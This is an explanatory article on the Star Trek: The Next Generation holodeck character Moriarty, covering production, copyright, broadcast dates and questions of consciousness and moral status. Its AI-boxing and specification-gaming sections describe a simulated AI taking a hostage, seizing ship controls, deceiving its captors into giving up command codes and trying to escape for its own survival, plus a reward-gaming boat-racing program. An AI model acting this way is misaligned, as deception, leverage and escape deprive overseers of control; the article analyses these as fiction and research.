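# Star Trek's Professor Moriarty: a self-aware holodeck character and his deception inside a nested simulation

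## The two episodes and how they were made

Professor Moriarty is a self-aware computer simulation in *Star Trek: The Next Generation* (1987–1994), an American science-fiction series about the crew of the starship Enterprise in the 24th century. He takes his name and manner from the arch-enemy of Sherlock Holmes in Arthur Conan Doyle's stories. He appears in two episodes, "Elementary, Dear Data" (1988) and "Ship in a Bottle" (1993). He begins as the villain of a detective game, discovers that he lives inside a simulation, and twice uses the ship as leverage to try to get out. The crew first persuade him to wait in computer storage. In the second episode they trick him into a simulated universe that he takes for the real one, and he is still there when the episode ends.

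### The holodeck

Moriarty is a character in the holodeck, a room on the Enterprise that simulates places, objects and people. When switched off, it is an empty chamber with a yellow grid on black walls. When a user names a program, the room fills with projected light, force fields and replicated matter, which the ship's machines assemble on demand, as they do the crew's food. The user can walk through the simulation, touch what is in it and talk to the characters, though some are little more than moving background. Users give orders by voice or call up the arch, a doorway-shaped control terminal that appears in the scene.

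A holodeck scene can seem far larger than the room that holds it, and people inside can apparently walk off in different directions, as three officers do in the second episode while exploring what they take to be a whole starship. Viewers have wondered how this could happen in one room. A commenter in MetaFilter's *Ship in a Bottle Rewatch* (2021) suggested that the holodeck surrounds each person with a separate projection, an explanation as plausible as any other.

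The holodeck has safety limits that keep simulated violence from injuring users, and switching them off normally takes the authority of two senior officers. Its contents vanish or fall apart outside the door. In "Ship in a Bottle", Picard shows Moriarty this by tossing a book out of the holodeck, where it disappears (DeCandido, 2012, *Star Trek: The Next Generation Rewatch*).

The scripts sometimes break the rule that simulated things cannot exist outside the holodeck. In the first episode of the series, a boy falls into a simulated stream and walks out still wet. In "Elementary, Dear Data", a sheet of paper with a drawing by Moriarty survives in the corridor, left over from an ending that the producers discarded. The episode's entry on Fandom, a host of fan encyclopedias, proposes that the replicator had made a real copy of the drawing. This fits the way the holodeck works, because replicated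 water or paper could outlast the program, while a man whom the computer sustains with light and force fields could not.

### The characters and the plots

Nine characters carry the story:

- Jean-Luc Picard (Patrick Stewart) is the captain, and he negotiates with Moriarty in both episodes.
- William Riker (Jonathan Frakes), the first officer, commands the bridge while Picard is in the holodeck.
- Data (Brent Spiner), the second officer, is an android who has memorised every Holmes story and enjoys playing the detective.
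- Geordi La Forge (LeVar Burton) is the chief engineer, and Dr Watson to Data's Holmes.
- Katherine Pulaski (Diana Muldaur), the ship's doctor in the second season, doubts that Data could solve a mystery he has not already read.
- Deanna Troi (Marina Sirtis), the ship's counsellor, is half human and can sense what others feel.
- Reginald Barclay (Dwight Schultz) is an awkward engineer with a past obsession with holodeck fantasies.
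- James Moriarty (Daniel Davis) is the simulated professor. Davis played him again in 2023.
- Countess Regina Bartholomew (Stephanie Beacham) is another holodeck character, written to be the love of Moriarty's life. Conan Doyle has no such person.

In "Elementary, Dear Data", Data spoils a Holmes game by recognising the plot at once, and Pulaski bets that he couldn't solve a new mystery. La Forge asks the computer for an opponent who can defeat Data. The computer creates a Moriarty who notices the holodeck's control arch, learns to use it, kidnaps Pulaski and draws a picture of the Enterprise, which no Victorian could know about. He soon has enough control of the ship to shake it. Picard and Data enter the holodeck to talk to him. Moriarty asks to go on existing, and Picard replies that Moriarty cannot live outside the holodeck but that the computer can keep him until someone finds a way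 for him to leave. Moriarty releases Pulaski and gives up control of the ship, and Picard stores him in the computer.

"Ship in a Bottle" takes place four years later. Barclay finds Moriarty while repairing a fault in the Holmes program and activates him. Moriarty is angry at the delay. He says his mind alone can sustain him, then walks out of the door and does not vanish. He next wants the Countess to join him, and when Picard hesitates, he appears to seize the ship. Data then works out that nobody has left the holodeck. Moriarty has surrounded Picard, Data and Barclay with a false Enterprise (Moriarty's copy), where Picard has just spoken his command codes, which give control of the ship's computer. Moriarty uses the codes to take the real ship. Picard responds with a nested simulation, which is a simulation that runs inside another. He uses the simulated holodeck in Moriarty's copy to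 create a second false Enterprise (Picard's copy). Moriarty and the Countess believe that the crew have beamed them into the real world, so they hand back control and leave in a shuttle. Barclay moves their program into a small memory module with enough capacity for a lifetime of travel. Picard wonders aloud whether his own world might be running in a box on someone's table. Once he is alone, Barclay tells the computer to end the program, but nothing happens.

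### A case of AI boxing

AI boxing means isolating an AI system from the outside world so that it cannot act there. The person who decides whether to let it out is called the gatekeeper. The standing worry is that a clever enough system could use argument, bargaining or deception to get the gatekeeper to release it, even if it can only talk.

In Moriarty's story, the holodeck is the box and Picard is the gatekeeper. Moriarty first takes a hostage and threatens the ship, then pleads for his life. In the second episode, he tricks Picard into handing over the command codes without knowing it. The holodeck never fully contains him, because it shares a computer with the ship. The ending is less usual, because Picard keeps Moriarty contained by convincing him that he has escaped. Since the story is fiction, it can illustrate the problem clearly but can't provide evidence about real AI systems.

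### Writing and filming the first episode

Brian Alan Lane wrote "Elementary, Dear Data", and Rob Bowman directed it. It was Lane's only script for the series, according to StarTrek.com's *28 Years Later... It's Still "Elementary, Dear Data"* (2016). Maurice Hurley, a co-executive producer, traced the idea to "The Big Goodbye", a first-season episode in which the holodeck traps Picard and others among gangsters in a simulated 1941. Data's taste for Holmes came from another first-season episode, "Lonely Among Us". Newbold's *"Elementary, Dear Data" Turns 30* credits both episodes.

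The work went fast. A writers' strike had stopped production from March to August 1988 and pushed the new season back to late November. The second revised final draft is dated 12 October, less than eight weeks before broadcast. Bowman remembered the original draft as beautiful and long enough for two hours of television, so the writers must have cut a good deal from it.

Much of the money went into a London street the crew built indoors. TrekCore's *Behind the Scenes*, a fan site's page on the episode, puts the cost at $135,000 and the building time at three days. Bowman guessed the cost was about $200,000. To recover some of it, the producers cut his schedule from eight days to seven. He was still cross about it years later and said his drift away from Star Trek began with that decision. The episode earned Emmy nominations for art direction and costume design.

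Davis told StarTrek.com that he first played a stock villain, and then a being who knows he is not real but feels real. He compared the part to Pinocchio.

### The dispute with the Conan Doyle estate

The staff had assumed that Holmes was in the public domain. After the broadcast, Conan Doyle's estate told Paramount, the studio behind the series, that he was not. According to TrekCore, the studio was ordered to pay full usage fees. According to a better-sourced account, found on both StarTrek.com and Fandom, which cites a page of the published *Star Trek: The Next Generation Companion*, the estate asked for a fee if the studio used the character again.

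A contributor to Wikipedia's *Talk:Ship in a Bottle*, the discussion page for the article on the episode, offers an explanation of how someone could still own a character from 1893. American copyright on works of that age then lasted 75 years from publication. Moriarty also figures in *The Valley of Fear*, published in 1914 and 1915, so in 1988 that book still had a year or two of protection left. The last Holmes stories date from 1927 and had longer to run. No American court had settled whether a producer could safely use the characters as they appeared in the older stories, which were out of copyright. The contributor is not an authority, but the arithmetic is correct, and a cautious studio would rather pay than test the question in court.

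*Beam Me Up Sherlock* (Ostrom, 2021) repeats a Holmes enthusiast's account that the Conan Doyle estate rudely turned away Gene Roddenberry, the creator of Star Trek, when he wanted to use Holmes in a television pilot in the 1970s. Roddenberry renamed the characters and made the pilot without Holmes.

The new dispute soon led the series to drop a scene. The third-season episode "The Defector" was to open with Data as Holmes. According to TrekCore's *Episode Behind the Scenes* page, the crew had already filmed that opening when a scene from Shakespeare's *Henry V* replaced it. After that, the producers stopped using Holmes.

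Jeri Taylor had not been on the staff then, but by the sixth season she was co-executive producer and decided to ask the estate again. She recalls on TrekCore's *Episode Behind the Scenes* page for "Ship in a Bottle" that the estate had been irritated with Paramount over the 1985 film *Young Sherlock Holmes* and had refused any further use of the characters. To her amazement, it was now willing to allow their use for "a very reasonable license fee".

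DeCandido goes further and says the estate objected only to the film, not the episode. That is hard to reconcile with the notice StarTrek.com describes. It is more likely that the estate had both complaints, and that its annoyance about the film turned a request for payment into a refusal. The two sides did reach an agreement. A viewer who saw a 2010 rerun reported a closing credit for use of the characters "by arrangement with Dame Jean Conan Doyle", the author's daughter.

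The writers could not use Moriarty for four years, and when they brought him back, they made the delay part of his grievance.

### Writing the second episode

René Echevarria wrote "Ship in a Bottle" and Alexander Singer directed it. The best account of the story's origin is in *TNG Flashback* (2015), a personal blog that gives no sources, so it deserves some caution. According to the blog, Taylor told Michael Piller, an executive producer by then busy with the spin-off *Deep Space Nine*, that the staff's first attempt at a new Holmes episode had failed. Piller remembered a pitch Echevarria had made years earlier, about characters who mistake a holodeck scenario for reality, and suggested using it to bring back Moriarty. Echevarria, who had only recently joined the staff, was surprised that anyone remembered the pitch.

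If the account is right, the staff first wanted another Holmes story, and Echevarria then adapted an older idea for the deception at the centre of its plot.

The layers of simulation confused even the people writing them, so Ronald D. Moore, another writer on the show, drew a large diagram of the worlds as boxes within boxes to help his colleagues keep track.

The writers added Barclay because they thought they needed someone who had missed the first encounter. He could let Moriarty out by accident, and the others could explain the past to him for the audience's benefit. They later decided that this mattered less than they had thought. Echevarria was still glad of the choice because he thought only Barclay could have made the last line work. Barclay has lost himself in the holodeck before, so he has more reason than most to check whether he is still in it.

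### The broadcast dates

Guides give three different dates for the first airing of "Ship in a Bottle". Some list 24 January 1993. Memory Alpha, the main Star Trek fan encyclopedia, and TrekCore's *Ship in a Bottle* page list 25 January, and DeCandido lists 26 January. StarTrek.com's anniversary articles date the first Moriarty episode to 5 December 1988 but don't give a day for the second.

The cause is syndication. Paramount sold the series to individual stations instead of showing it on one national network. According to *Star Trek TNG List of Lists* (Holtz, 1993), a fan's compilation from April of that year, Paramount sent each new episode to the stations by satellite at the weekend, and each station showed it whenever it liked within an official week that ran from Monday to Sunday. Some stations, mainly those Paramount owned, had special permission to show it a day early.

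The satellite feed for "Ship in a Bottle" began on Saturday 23 January 1993, and the official week ran from the 25th to the 31st. Stations allowed to air it early could show it on Sunday the 24th. Other stations could show it on the 25th, the first day of the official week, or on a later day that week, such as the 26th. The most exact date that covers the whole country is therefore the week of 25 January. The date for "Elementary, Dear Data" is similarly inexact, since 5 December 1988 was the Monday of its official week.

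## How a request for a worthy opponent produced a self-aware character

A bet about Data leads to Moriarty's creation. In the ship's lounge, La Forge is explaining to Data that a Holmes game is no fun if one player has memorised the answers. Pulaski overhears and tells La Forge he is wasting his time. She says Holmes understood the dark impulses that turn innocent people to evil. That understanding takes experience and intuition, and she thinks Data has neither.

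Data accepts the challenge and asks the computer for a new mystery in the Holmes style. The computer combines pieces of two existing stories, and Data recognises both. Pulaski calls him a fraud. He protests that he reasoned from the general to the specific, just as Holmes did. Because Data knows both stories by heart, the puzzle can't test whether he could solve an unfamiliar one.

La Forge words the next order himself, asking for a mystery with an adversary capable of defeating Data. On the bridge, Worf, the security officer, notices an odd power surge, but it passes before anyone investigates. On the simulated London street, a man who has been watching the officers looks dazed for a moment and tells his companion that he feels like a new man.

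La Forge sees his mistake only after Moriarty kidnaps Pulaski. Picard asks him at a staff meeting whether he had wanted an opponent worthy of Holmes, and La Forge realises he said "Data" instead. Nobody settles the bet. Data solves an unrelated murder while searching for Pulaski, but she is a prisoner and doesn't see it.

### What it took to defeat Data

An opponent designed only to match Holmes would have been a clever Victorian. Conan Doyle gave his Moriarty a good education and a great talent for mathematics, which was enough against Holmes because both men lived in the same London and knew of no other world. Such a character would have had no hope against Data, who has read the Holmes stories and can freeze the program or walk out the door. He could trouble the detective Data is playing, but he would have no way to reach Data himself while he believed London was the whole world.

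To meet La Forge's wording, the computer had to give the new Moriarty three things that no Holmes villain needs: plans that Conan Doyle never wrote, access to the ship's records so that he could find out who his opponent really was, and enough control over the holodeck that Data could not simply switch him off. Moriarty turns out to have all three. According to Fandom, La Forge works out that his instruction also triggered the override that stops the crew from ending the program.

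Data suggests at the meeting that Moriarty would also need consciousness to beat him. In *Who is Professor James Moriarty?*, an article on the official Star Trek site, Krishna (2023) likewise explains that only a conscious holodeck character could outthink Data.

That step is weaker than it sounds. Chess programs have beaten the best human players since the 1990s, and hardly anyone thinks those programs are conscious. Defeating someone takes ability, and whether any kind of ability requires awareness is an open question. Readers of DeCandido's *Star Trek* rewatch suggested simpler ways to carry out the order. One proposed letting Moriarty cheat by basing his plans on whatever Data was planning. Another pointed out that the computer could have challenged Data to a whistling or joke-telling contest, since La Forge never said what the opponent had to beat Data at.

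A third reader argued that if the computer judged that only an original, conscious thinker could defeat Data, it must have rated Data as something similar, which would have answered Pulaski's question before the game began. The argument is ingenious, but it relies on the same doubtful step. The story is easier to follow if the viewer accepts the premise that, in its world, any mind good enough to beat Data is also aware.

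### An instruction met to the letter

The computer followed the wording of La Forge's request but produced something far from what he wanted. AI researchers call a related failure specification gaming, in which a system satisfies the wording of its goal but misses the purpose. OpenAI described a well-known case in 2016. It had trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points, which the game gives for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where it could circle indefinitely, hitting the same targets as they reappeared. It scored higher than human players without ever finishing the race.

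Both cases happened because La Forge and the OpenAI researchers left out a condition that seemed too obvious to state. La Forge assumed that the opponent would stay inside the game, as every earlier holodeck villain had when the holodeck was working normally. Asking for an opponent who could defeat Holmes would have implied that limit, but he asked for one who could defeat Data.

The analogy is limited, however. The boat program found a shortcut, while the Enterprise's computer took what was probably the hardest route available, building a new mind when a much simpler contest would have met the request. The holodeck also creates a finished character from one spoken sentence in seconds. Developers train a real model by adjusting it over a vast number of examples, so an unwanted habit can develop gradually, without any single sentence necessarily causing it. Nobody knows how to produce consciousness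 on request, or how to tell whether training has produced it by accident.

La Forge blames himself for misspeaking a single word. Picard reassures him, and the episode doesn't pursue the matter further. La Forge made the mistake, but the holodeck's design made it dangerous. People often misspeak, so a computer that can create a dangerous mind for a game should at least confirm that the user meant the request. The holodeck computer didn't do this, and the crew had no rule requiring it.

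### The signs of awareness

The crew have no instrument that detects consciousness. They infer it, mostly from what Moriarty does:

- He notices the control arch when La Forge calls for it. Other characters carry on as if nothing were there.
- He says the word "arch" himself, and when the terminal appears he asks the computer what it is for. He goes on asking questions, and comes to describe the computer as a power wiser than the oracle at Delphi.
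- He greets Data and La Forge as Holmes and Watson, then says that they are not Holmes and Watson. He complains of images and thoughts that he doesn't understand and can't get rid of.
- He draws the Enterprise. He has pictured it as a monstrous shape adrift in emptiness, with himself on it like a fly on a turtle's back.
- He stops behaving like the villain he was written to be. He serves his hostage tea and crumpets, addresses Data by his real name, and tells Picard that he has changed and only wants to continue to exist.

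The drawing frightens Data most, and he leaves the holodeck as soon as he has seen it, but it is rather poor evidence of a mind. It shows that information about the ship has reached a character who should have none, and a faulty program could leak a picture without being aware of anything. The confusion over Holmes and Watson is better evidence because Moriarty compares his script with what he observes and trusts the observation.

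His change of character is harder to judge. In a review of the episode, the m0vie blog interprets his restraint as growth, because Conan Doyle's Moriarty would have done far more damage with control of a starship. But Moriarty still kidnaps a woman and shakes the ship, and he calls himself civilised but dangerous. His purpose is to win, so he might also be courteous because it works better than threats. In the second episode he again assures Picard that his criminal past is only fiction, "the scribbling of an Englishman dead now for four centuries", while deceiving him about the room they are standing in. His claims about his own character are therefore weak evidence that he has changed, although his skill at lying hardly counts against his having a mind.

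It is also unclear when the change happened. La Forge calls for the arch before he gives the order for a worthy opponent, so Moriarty notices it while he is supposedly still an ordinary character. Parrent (2017), in *Holo-Pursuits*, a doctoral thesis on Star Trek's holographic characters, takes this to mean that Moriarty was already becoming aware. Moriarty looks surprised too early for the old program to have simply stored the sight of the arch for his new self to make sense of later. The most likely explanation is a mistake in the script, since the power surge and his remark about feeling like a new man both follow the order.

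Troi senses a unifying force, or a single consciousness, at work in the holodeck. This evidence doesn't depend on Moriarty's behaviour, and within the fiction it is close to a direct reading of a mind. It therefore gives viewers a better reason to believe he has one than anything he says. People who wonder whether real machines have minds lack this kind of evidence.

### Moriarty's appeal to Descartes

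When Picard tells Moriarty that he is not alive, Moriarty points out that Data is a machine and asks whether that is all he is. Picard answers that Data is more. Moriarty then asks whether the definition of life is *cogito ergo sum*, Latin for "I think, therefore I am". Picard says that it is one possible definition, and Moriarty replies that it is the only one that matters to him.

The phrase comes from René Descartes, the 17th-century French philosopher, who was looking for something he could not doubt. He imagined a powerful deceiver who falsified everything he saw and felt, so that he could not trust even his belief that he had a body. He could still be certain that he existed, because to be deceived he had to be thinking, and to be thinking he had to exist. Doubting his existence would only confirm it, since doubting is a kind of thinking.

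Descartes's argument appeals to Moriarty because he is living in something very like the situation Descartes had to imagine. He has learned that his street, his laboratory and his hands are projections. But if he is thinking, he can be certain that he exists, whatever Picard says about holographic images.

Picard cannot share that certainty, because only the one doing the thinking can start from "I think". For Picard, the argument becomes "Moriarty thinks, therefore Moriarty exists", and he doubts that Moriarty thinks. Hearing Moriarty say the words doesn't remove that doubt, since a program could repeat them from a copy of Descartes, and Moriarty has access to the ship's library. So even if Moriarty is conscious, he can't use this argument to prove it to anyone else.

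Moriarty also uses "I think, therefore I am" to prove more than it can. Descartes offered it as proof that a thinker exists, not as a definition of life. He regarded animals as living machines that did not think, so in his view many things are alive without thinking. The phrase also doesn't support Moriarty's claim that he might survive outside the holodeck. In "Ship in a Bottle", he argues that a conscious being has will and that a strong enough will might hold him together outside, and he recites the phrase as he steps into the corridor.

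Descartes believed that the mind is a separate, non-physical thing. *Brain and Dualism in Star Trek* (Grech, 2013) traces this doctrine, called dualism, through the series. But even if a mind can exist without a body, it doesn't follow that it can keep a body made of light from falling apart. Moriarty probably knows this. He never leaves the holodeck, and he uses the philosophy to make his trick convincing.

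Descartes would probably not have sided with Moriarty. As Parrent points out, Pulaski's complaint about Data resembles Descartes's view of machines. Descartes thought that each part of a machine could serve only a particular purpose, and that no machine could have enough parts to cope with all the events of life, as reason can. Moriarty copes with finding himself on a starship in the wrong century, so either he has reason or Descartes's test for it is inadequate.

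### A person, or a performance of one

Moriarty's moral status, meaning whether his interests count for their own sake, depends on all this. If they do count, the crew have created a person and not just a dangerous malfunction that can talk.

The best argument on Moriarty's side is the comparison with Data. Picard says Data is more than a machine but does not explain why, or why the same could not be true of Moriarty. Parrent suspects the reason is social, because Data is a friend and colleague, whereas Moriarty began as an evening's entertainment. Pulaski's behavior shows how unreliable such reactions are. She treats Data as a calculator but, as another of DeCandido's readers noticed, has tea with a hologram and talks to him as a person.

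Later in the same season, a hearing in "The Measure of a Man" has to decide whether Data is Starfleet's property. The scientist who wants to take him apart defines sentience as intelligence, self-awareness and consciousness, and according to DeCandido's *Star Trek* recap, Picard quickly establishes that Data has the first two. Moriarty would meet those two criteria as easily, because he outwits the crew and can say what he is, where he is and what he stands to lose. Consciousness is harder to establish for both of them. The hearing does not settle whether Data is conscious, but the judge rules that he is free to choose for himself.

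The opposing argument is that the holodeck routinely produces characters who seem real, and the crew switch them off without guilt. A holodeck barman who says he is sad is playing his part. The same computer writes Moriarty's lines, and if someone asks it for an exceptional adversary, a moving speech about wanting to live may simply be better dialogue. On this view, there is no one behind the speech, just as there is no Hamlet behind an actor's lines. Unlike Data, who has his own brain, Moriarty runs on the computer that also manages the ship's plumbing and dinner menu.

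This argument explains Moriarty's speeches better than his actions. An actor can play a chess champion without being good at chess, but Moriarty learns the ship's systems, devises a plan and takes control, so at least his intelligence is real. He could still be intelligent without having conscious experience, and no further cleverness could rule that out.

The philosopher Ned Block has called a version of this the harder problem of consciousness. His example is Commander Data, a robot that behaves as people do but is built quite differently inside. People know that they are conscious, but they do not know whether this is due to the way their minds are organised, which Data might share, or to their biology, which he lacks. *Evil Doctor, Ethical Android* (2017), an article in the *Journal of Science Fiction*, applies the problem to Data and concludes that the series never lets viewers know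 whether he is conscious. Moriarty is even further from the human case, because he doesn't have a separate body or brain to examine.

If nobody can prove the point either way, it matters who has the burden of proof. Richard Hanley, a philosopher who wrote *The Metaphysics of Star Trek* (1997), puts it on those who deny that Data is a person, and says he need not offer positive arguments for machine intelligence. In *Smith on Hanley, 'The Metaphysics of Star Trek'* (1998), Smith wanted arguments that Data is a person and did not find Hanley's reasons for omitting them compelling.

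Her complaint has more force for Moriarty than for Data. Data has years of service and friendship behind him, so a sceptic would have to justify treating him as equipment. Moriarty was created by a machine that makes convincing fakes, so it is fair to ask for more evidence than his own conviction. He questions his own script and carries out plans, and Troi's reading is stronger evidence still. Together, these make it reasonable to treat him as a person within the story. Daniel Davis understood the part that way too. Memory Alpha quotes him describing the script as a story about a sentient hologram who works out things nobody expected him to.

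Picard seems to reach much the same conclusion, though summaries of the first episode disagree about how soon. Krishna says Picard doesn't dispute that Moriarty is alive, while Parrent says Picard accepts that Moriarty is conscious but denies that he is alive. In the dialogue, Picard begins with a flat denial and ends by telling Moriarty that he does not want to kill him, which suggests he sees Moriarty as more than an image. By the second episode he is calling Moriarty "in essence a new life form".

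The moral status of current AI models is also disputed. Anthropic has said it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status, while Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, argues that AIs are not conscious and do not suffer (*Can AI 'feel' pain?*, *Business Standard*, October 2026).

### The Countess

In "Ship in a Bottle", Picard believes Moriarty has walked off the holodeck and shows him the stars from the ship's lounge. Moriarty is delighted, then realises how alone he is. He asks Picard to bring out the Countess and make her conscious, as he is.

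Picard gives two reasons for refusing. Nobody understands how Moriarty came about or how he can survive outside the holodeck, so an attempt to repeat it might fail. Even if he expected it to work, Picard doesn't think he could approve it. The crew made Moriarty by accident, and Picard finds the moral questions raised by deliberately making another such being overwhelming. TrekToday's *Retro Review* mentions only the ethical reason, while DeCandido's *Star Trek* recap of this episode mentions only the lack of understanding. The difference matters because more research could provide the missing knowledge but wouldn't resolve the ethical objection.

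Moriarty replies that Picard is keeping him from the woman he loves in order to ease his own conscience. This is unfair to Picard, who is worried about what he would be bringing into the world. Parrent compares Picard to Victor Frankenstein, who fears that the mate his creature demands may turn out worse than the first creature. But the complaint is partly fair, because Picard loses nothing by being cautious, while Moriarty would have to live alone. Picard softens the refusal by arguing that haste could endanger the Countess, and promises that his officers will look into moving her off the holodeck.

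Moriarty does not wait for permission. Barclay goes to the holodeck to prepare a transporter test and meets the Countess, who charms him with stories of her travels. Moriarty then comes in and explains that he has given her consciousness. The news makes Barclay uneasy, but he had been happily talking to her until then and could not tell from the conversation whether she was aware.

The episode never shows how Moriarty gave the Countess a mind. Perhaps he gave the computer an order like La Forge's, this time intending the result. The only evidence that it worked is his own claim, and he is lying to Barclay about nearly everything else. Troi takes no reading of the Countess. Moriarty resents having been made as a plaything for Data, but if his claim is true, he has deliberately given a mind to a woman whom the program designed to love him.

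## Picard's promise and Moriarty's four years in storage

In his first attempt to stay alive, Moriarty kidnaps Pulaski and hides her in an abandoned warehouse, where he pours her tea and questions her about the ship. She pretends never to have heard of Picard, but Moriarty already knows who he is. He has also built a crude machine there that transfers attitude control, which keeps the ship steady and correctly oriented, from the bridge to the holodeck. The ship lurches while the senior officers are still discussing him.

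Worf wants to go in after Moriarty, and Riker suggests destroying the holodeck's creations. Data and La Forge object that either plan could kill Pulaski. Picard decides to go in himself and beat Moriarty "by giving him everything he wants" (the m0vie blog, 2012).

The computer created Moriarty to defeat Data, so Data tries to end the program by conceding. As TrekToday notes, Moriarty won't let anyone switch him off. He has lost interest in the game and wants to go on existing, preferably outside the holodeck. Picard explains that nobody knows how to make holodeck matter permanent. Moriarty says he does not want to die, and Picard replies that he does not want to kill him. Moriarty says goodbye to Pulaski, then calls up the arch and returns control to the ship's computer.

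### Who gave what, and when

In Memory Alpha's account, Moriarty returns control of the ship and puts his fate in Picard's hands before Picard says that the crew will save his program and keep looking for a way out. Fandom and DeCandido's *Star Trek* recap give the same order. In TrekToday's account, Moriarty accepts the promise first and releases Pulaski afterwards, but Picard's words sound more like reassurance for a man who has already surrendered than like his side of a trade.

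If so, Moriarty gives up his hostage and the ship solely because Picard says he does not want to kill him. In return, Picard makes a brief promise. "You will not be extinguished," he tells Moriarty. The crew will save the program and, "hopefully, in time, when we know enough", bring him back in a form that can leave the holodeck.

Picard's only firm promise is to save Moriarty's program. The rest depends on a discovery that might never come. Nobody sets a date, names a person to do the work or agrees to wake Moriarty with a report. It isn't clear that Picard has promised any work at all. Memory Alpha and Fandom both say that he has. In Newbold's weaker version, the crew would bring Moriarty back if someone ever found a way, so Picard could keep his promise by waiting for the news.

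Nothing could have enforced either version of the promise. While Moriarty held the ship, breaking faith with him was dangerous. Once Picard ended the program, Moriarty could not complain, remind anyone of the promise or check whether anyone was keeping it, and he had no friend outside to do so for him. Whether the promise was kept depended on Picard's character and on the memories of the few officers who knew about it. Thomas Hobbes described this predicament in *Leviathan* (1651). He wrote that where no power stands over both parties, whoever performs first has no assurance that the other will do the same, and so betrays himself to his enemy.

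Moriarty had little leverage, so he may still have been sensible to accept Picard's promise while he looked reasonable. His worst threat was to wreck the ship, which would have killed him too because he ran on its computer. Another starship, the Victory, was due within days, and its crew could have come to help. Above all, no threat could make Picard do something that nobody knew how to do.

The order of events also affects how far the promise binds Picard. Most people think a promise made under threat counts for little, so Picard could claim he had no choice if he gave his word to save Dr. Pulaski. He can't use that excuse if she was already free and he already controlled the ship when he made the promise.

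### The ending the producers discarded

The production team first filmed a harsher ending, which Maurice Hurley later described in an interview. In that version, Data carries the drawing of the Enterprise out of the holodeck and the paper stays intact. Picard reasons that the system that keeps holodeck matter inside must have broken down, and that if paper can leave, so can Moriarty. But he tells Moriarty that leaving is impossible, and gets his ship back.

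Hurley's claim that Picard "knew" Moriarty could leave is too strong. A sheet of paper only has to stay intact outside the holodeck, but Moriarty also has to think, and his mind runs on the ship's computer. His body might have survived in the corridor without his mind. Still, Picard would have had good reason to suspect that Moriarty could leave, and he could have learned more by carrying a teacup off the holodeck.

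This ending would have changed what the promise meant. In the broadcast version, Picard tells Moriarty the truth as he understands it, so the promise is worth something even though nobody can enforce it. In the discarded version, Picard thinks he already knows enough, so "When we know enough" is a lie. Storage keeps Moriarty alive in the broadcast version until someone can help him, but in the discarded one it would imprison a man who could have walked out. Moriarty would also be right when he tells Picard four years later that he no longer believes he is unable to leave.

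Gene Roddenberry had the ending removed, but accounts of his reason differ. According to DeCandido, Roddenberry said that it made Picard look cruel. Fandom, citing the book *Captains' Logs*, reports that it made Picard look deceitful. WhatCulture's list of *Star Trek* holodeck facts presents the objection as what Hurley believed Roddenberry felt, which is probably the safest wording, since Hurley seems to be the source for the whole story. "Deceitful" has the better source and is a complaint about Picard's honesty. "Cruel" is the more serious charge and concerns what happens to Moriarty.

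Hurley disagreed with the decision. He thought the trick made Picard look clever, and that anyone dealing with perhaps the greatest criminal mind in literature had to be careful. That is a fair defence of lying to a kidnapper. But the lie would have stayed in effect after Pulaski was safe, for as long as Moriarty remained in the computer, and Hurley's argument doesn't justify that unless Moriarty was too dangerous ever to release. Picard would have needed to decide that openly, perhaps with advice from Starfleet, instead of just leaving the lie in place.

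Because of the cut, Picard does not trick Moriarty until "Ship in a Bottle". Roddenberry died in 1991, more than a year before that episode aired.

### What storage was like

The crew put Moriarty in protected memory, a part of the computer's storage that ordinary holodeck programs don't use, and assumed he would feel nothing there. When Barclay opens the file and tells him four years have passed, Moriarty says it seemed longer. Barclay objects that Moriarty can't possibly have been aware of time. Moriarty answers that he was, in "brief terrifying periods of consciousness, disembodied, without substance", as a viewer quotes him on MetaFilter's *Star Trek* rewatch.

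TrekToday's later review describes Moriarty as fully conscious while trapped, but he speaks only of brief periods of consciousness. He also has to ask Barclay how long he has been away, and someone awake throughout might have had a guess. He describes something closer to waking repeatedly in the dark, with no body or senses, and without knowing whether it will end.

Moriarty could be making up his story of suffering. He spends most of the episode deceiving people, and the story is a good way to make Picard feel indebted to him. He also has a motive by then, because Barclay has just told him that he still can't exist outside the holodeck.

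Better evidence comes after Barclay puts Moriarty back into storage and leaves, when Moriarty restores himself to the holodeck without anyone's help. Some part of his program must have been running, or able to start itself, while the crew thought it was inactive. This shows that Barclay was wrong about how the storage worked, though it doesn't prove that Moriarty was awake during the four years.

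### What anyone had done for him

When Picard comes to the holodeck, he tells Moriarty nobody has forgotten him. According to DeCandido's *Star Trek* recap of the second episode, Picard says the finest minds in the Federation have tried to find a way for Moriarty to live outside the holodeck and have not succeeded. He also apologises, because he had no idea Moriarty would feel the time pass. Moriarty doesn't believe what Picard says about the Federation's efforts.

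Reviewers disagree about whether Moriarty is right to blame Picard. Doux Reviews (2018) jokes that Picard promised "Something Would Be Done" but, because this was episodic television, "Nothing Was Done". TrekToday thinks Moriarty is right to conclude that Picard forgot him. Tim Lynch's 1993 review describes Moriarty as annoyed that nothing has been done to help him, though it may only be reporting Moriarty's own opinion. Eruditorum Press' *A shadow, a story* finds his anger about the four years understandable but his grudge against Picard misguided.

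The disagreement is partly about what counts as evidence. Viewers saw nobody working on the problem in four years of episodes, and the m0vie blog says it was easy to guess in 1988 that they never would, because the series rarely returned to promises like this one. Within the story, the only evidence is Picard's statement that scientists tried and failed. The speaker is the real Picard, since Moriarty has not yet surrounded him with a false ship. But he is also trying to calm someone who once held his doctor hostage, and he gives no names, dates or results.

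The Enterprise crew itself shows little sign of having made any effort. Even Barclay, who was once obsessed with holodecks, has never heard of Moriarty, and finds him only because a character in the Holmes program is using the wrong hand. A commenter on MetaFilter pointed out that the crew had found promising leads, including Ira Graves, a scientist who moved his mind into Data's body later in the same season as the first Moriarty episode. Nobody mentions having followed this up.

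It seems likely that Picard passed the problem to specialists, heard that they had failed, and had no routine that would make him think about it again. The claim that nothing was done contradicts the dialogue, unless Picard is lying.

### Whether a pause does any harm

If the crew had been right and Moriarty had felt nothing, it is hard to see how four years in storage would have harmed him. The philosopher Thomas Nagel considers a similar case in his essay *Death* (1970). He thinks death is bad because it deprives people of the life they would otherwise have had, but he doesn't think a temporary suspension of life is a misfortune in itself. If doctors could freeze people without shortening their conscious lives, he writes, it would be a mistake to pity them while they were frozen.

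Moriarty fits this better than any human patient would. He doesn't age, so the years in storage used up none of his life. He had no family waiting and no career to interrupt. Pulaski was the nearest thing he had to a friend, and she warned him when they parted that she would be older when they next met. She had left the ship by the time he woke. That was a real loss, but a small one, because he had known her for only an afternoon.

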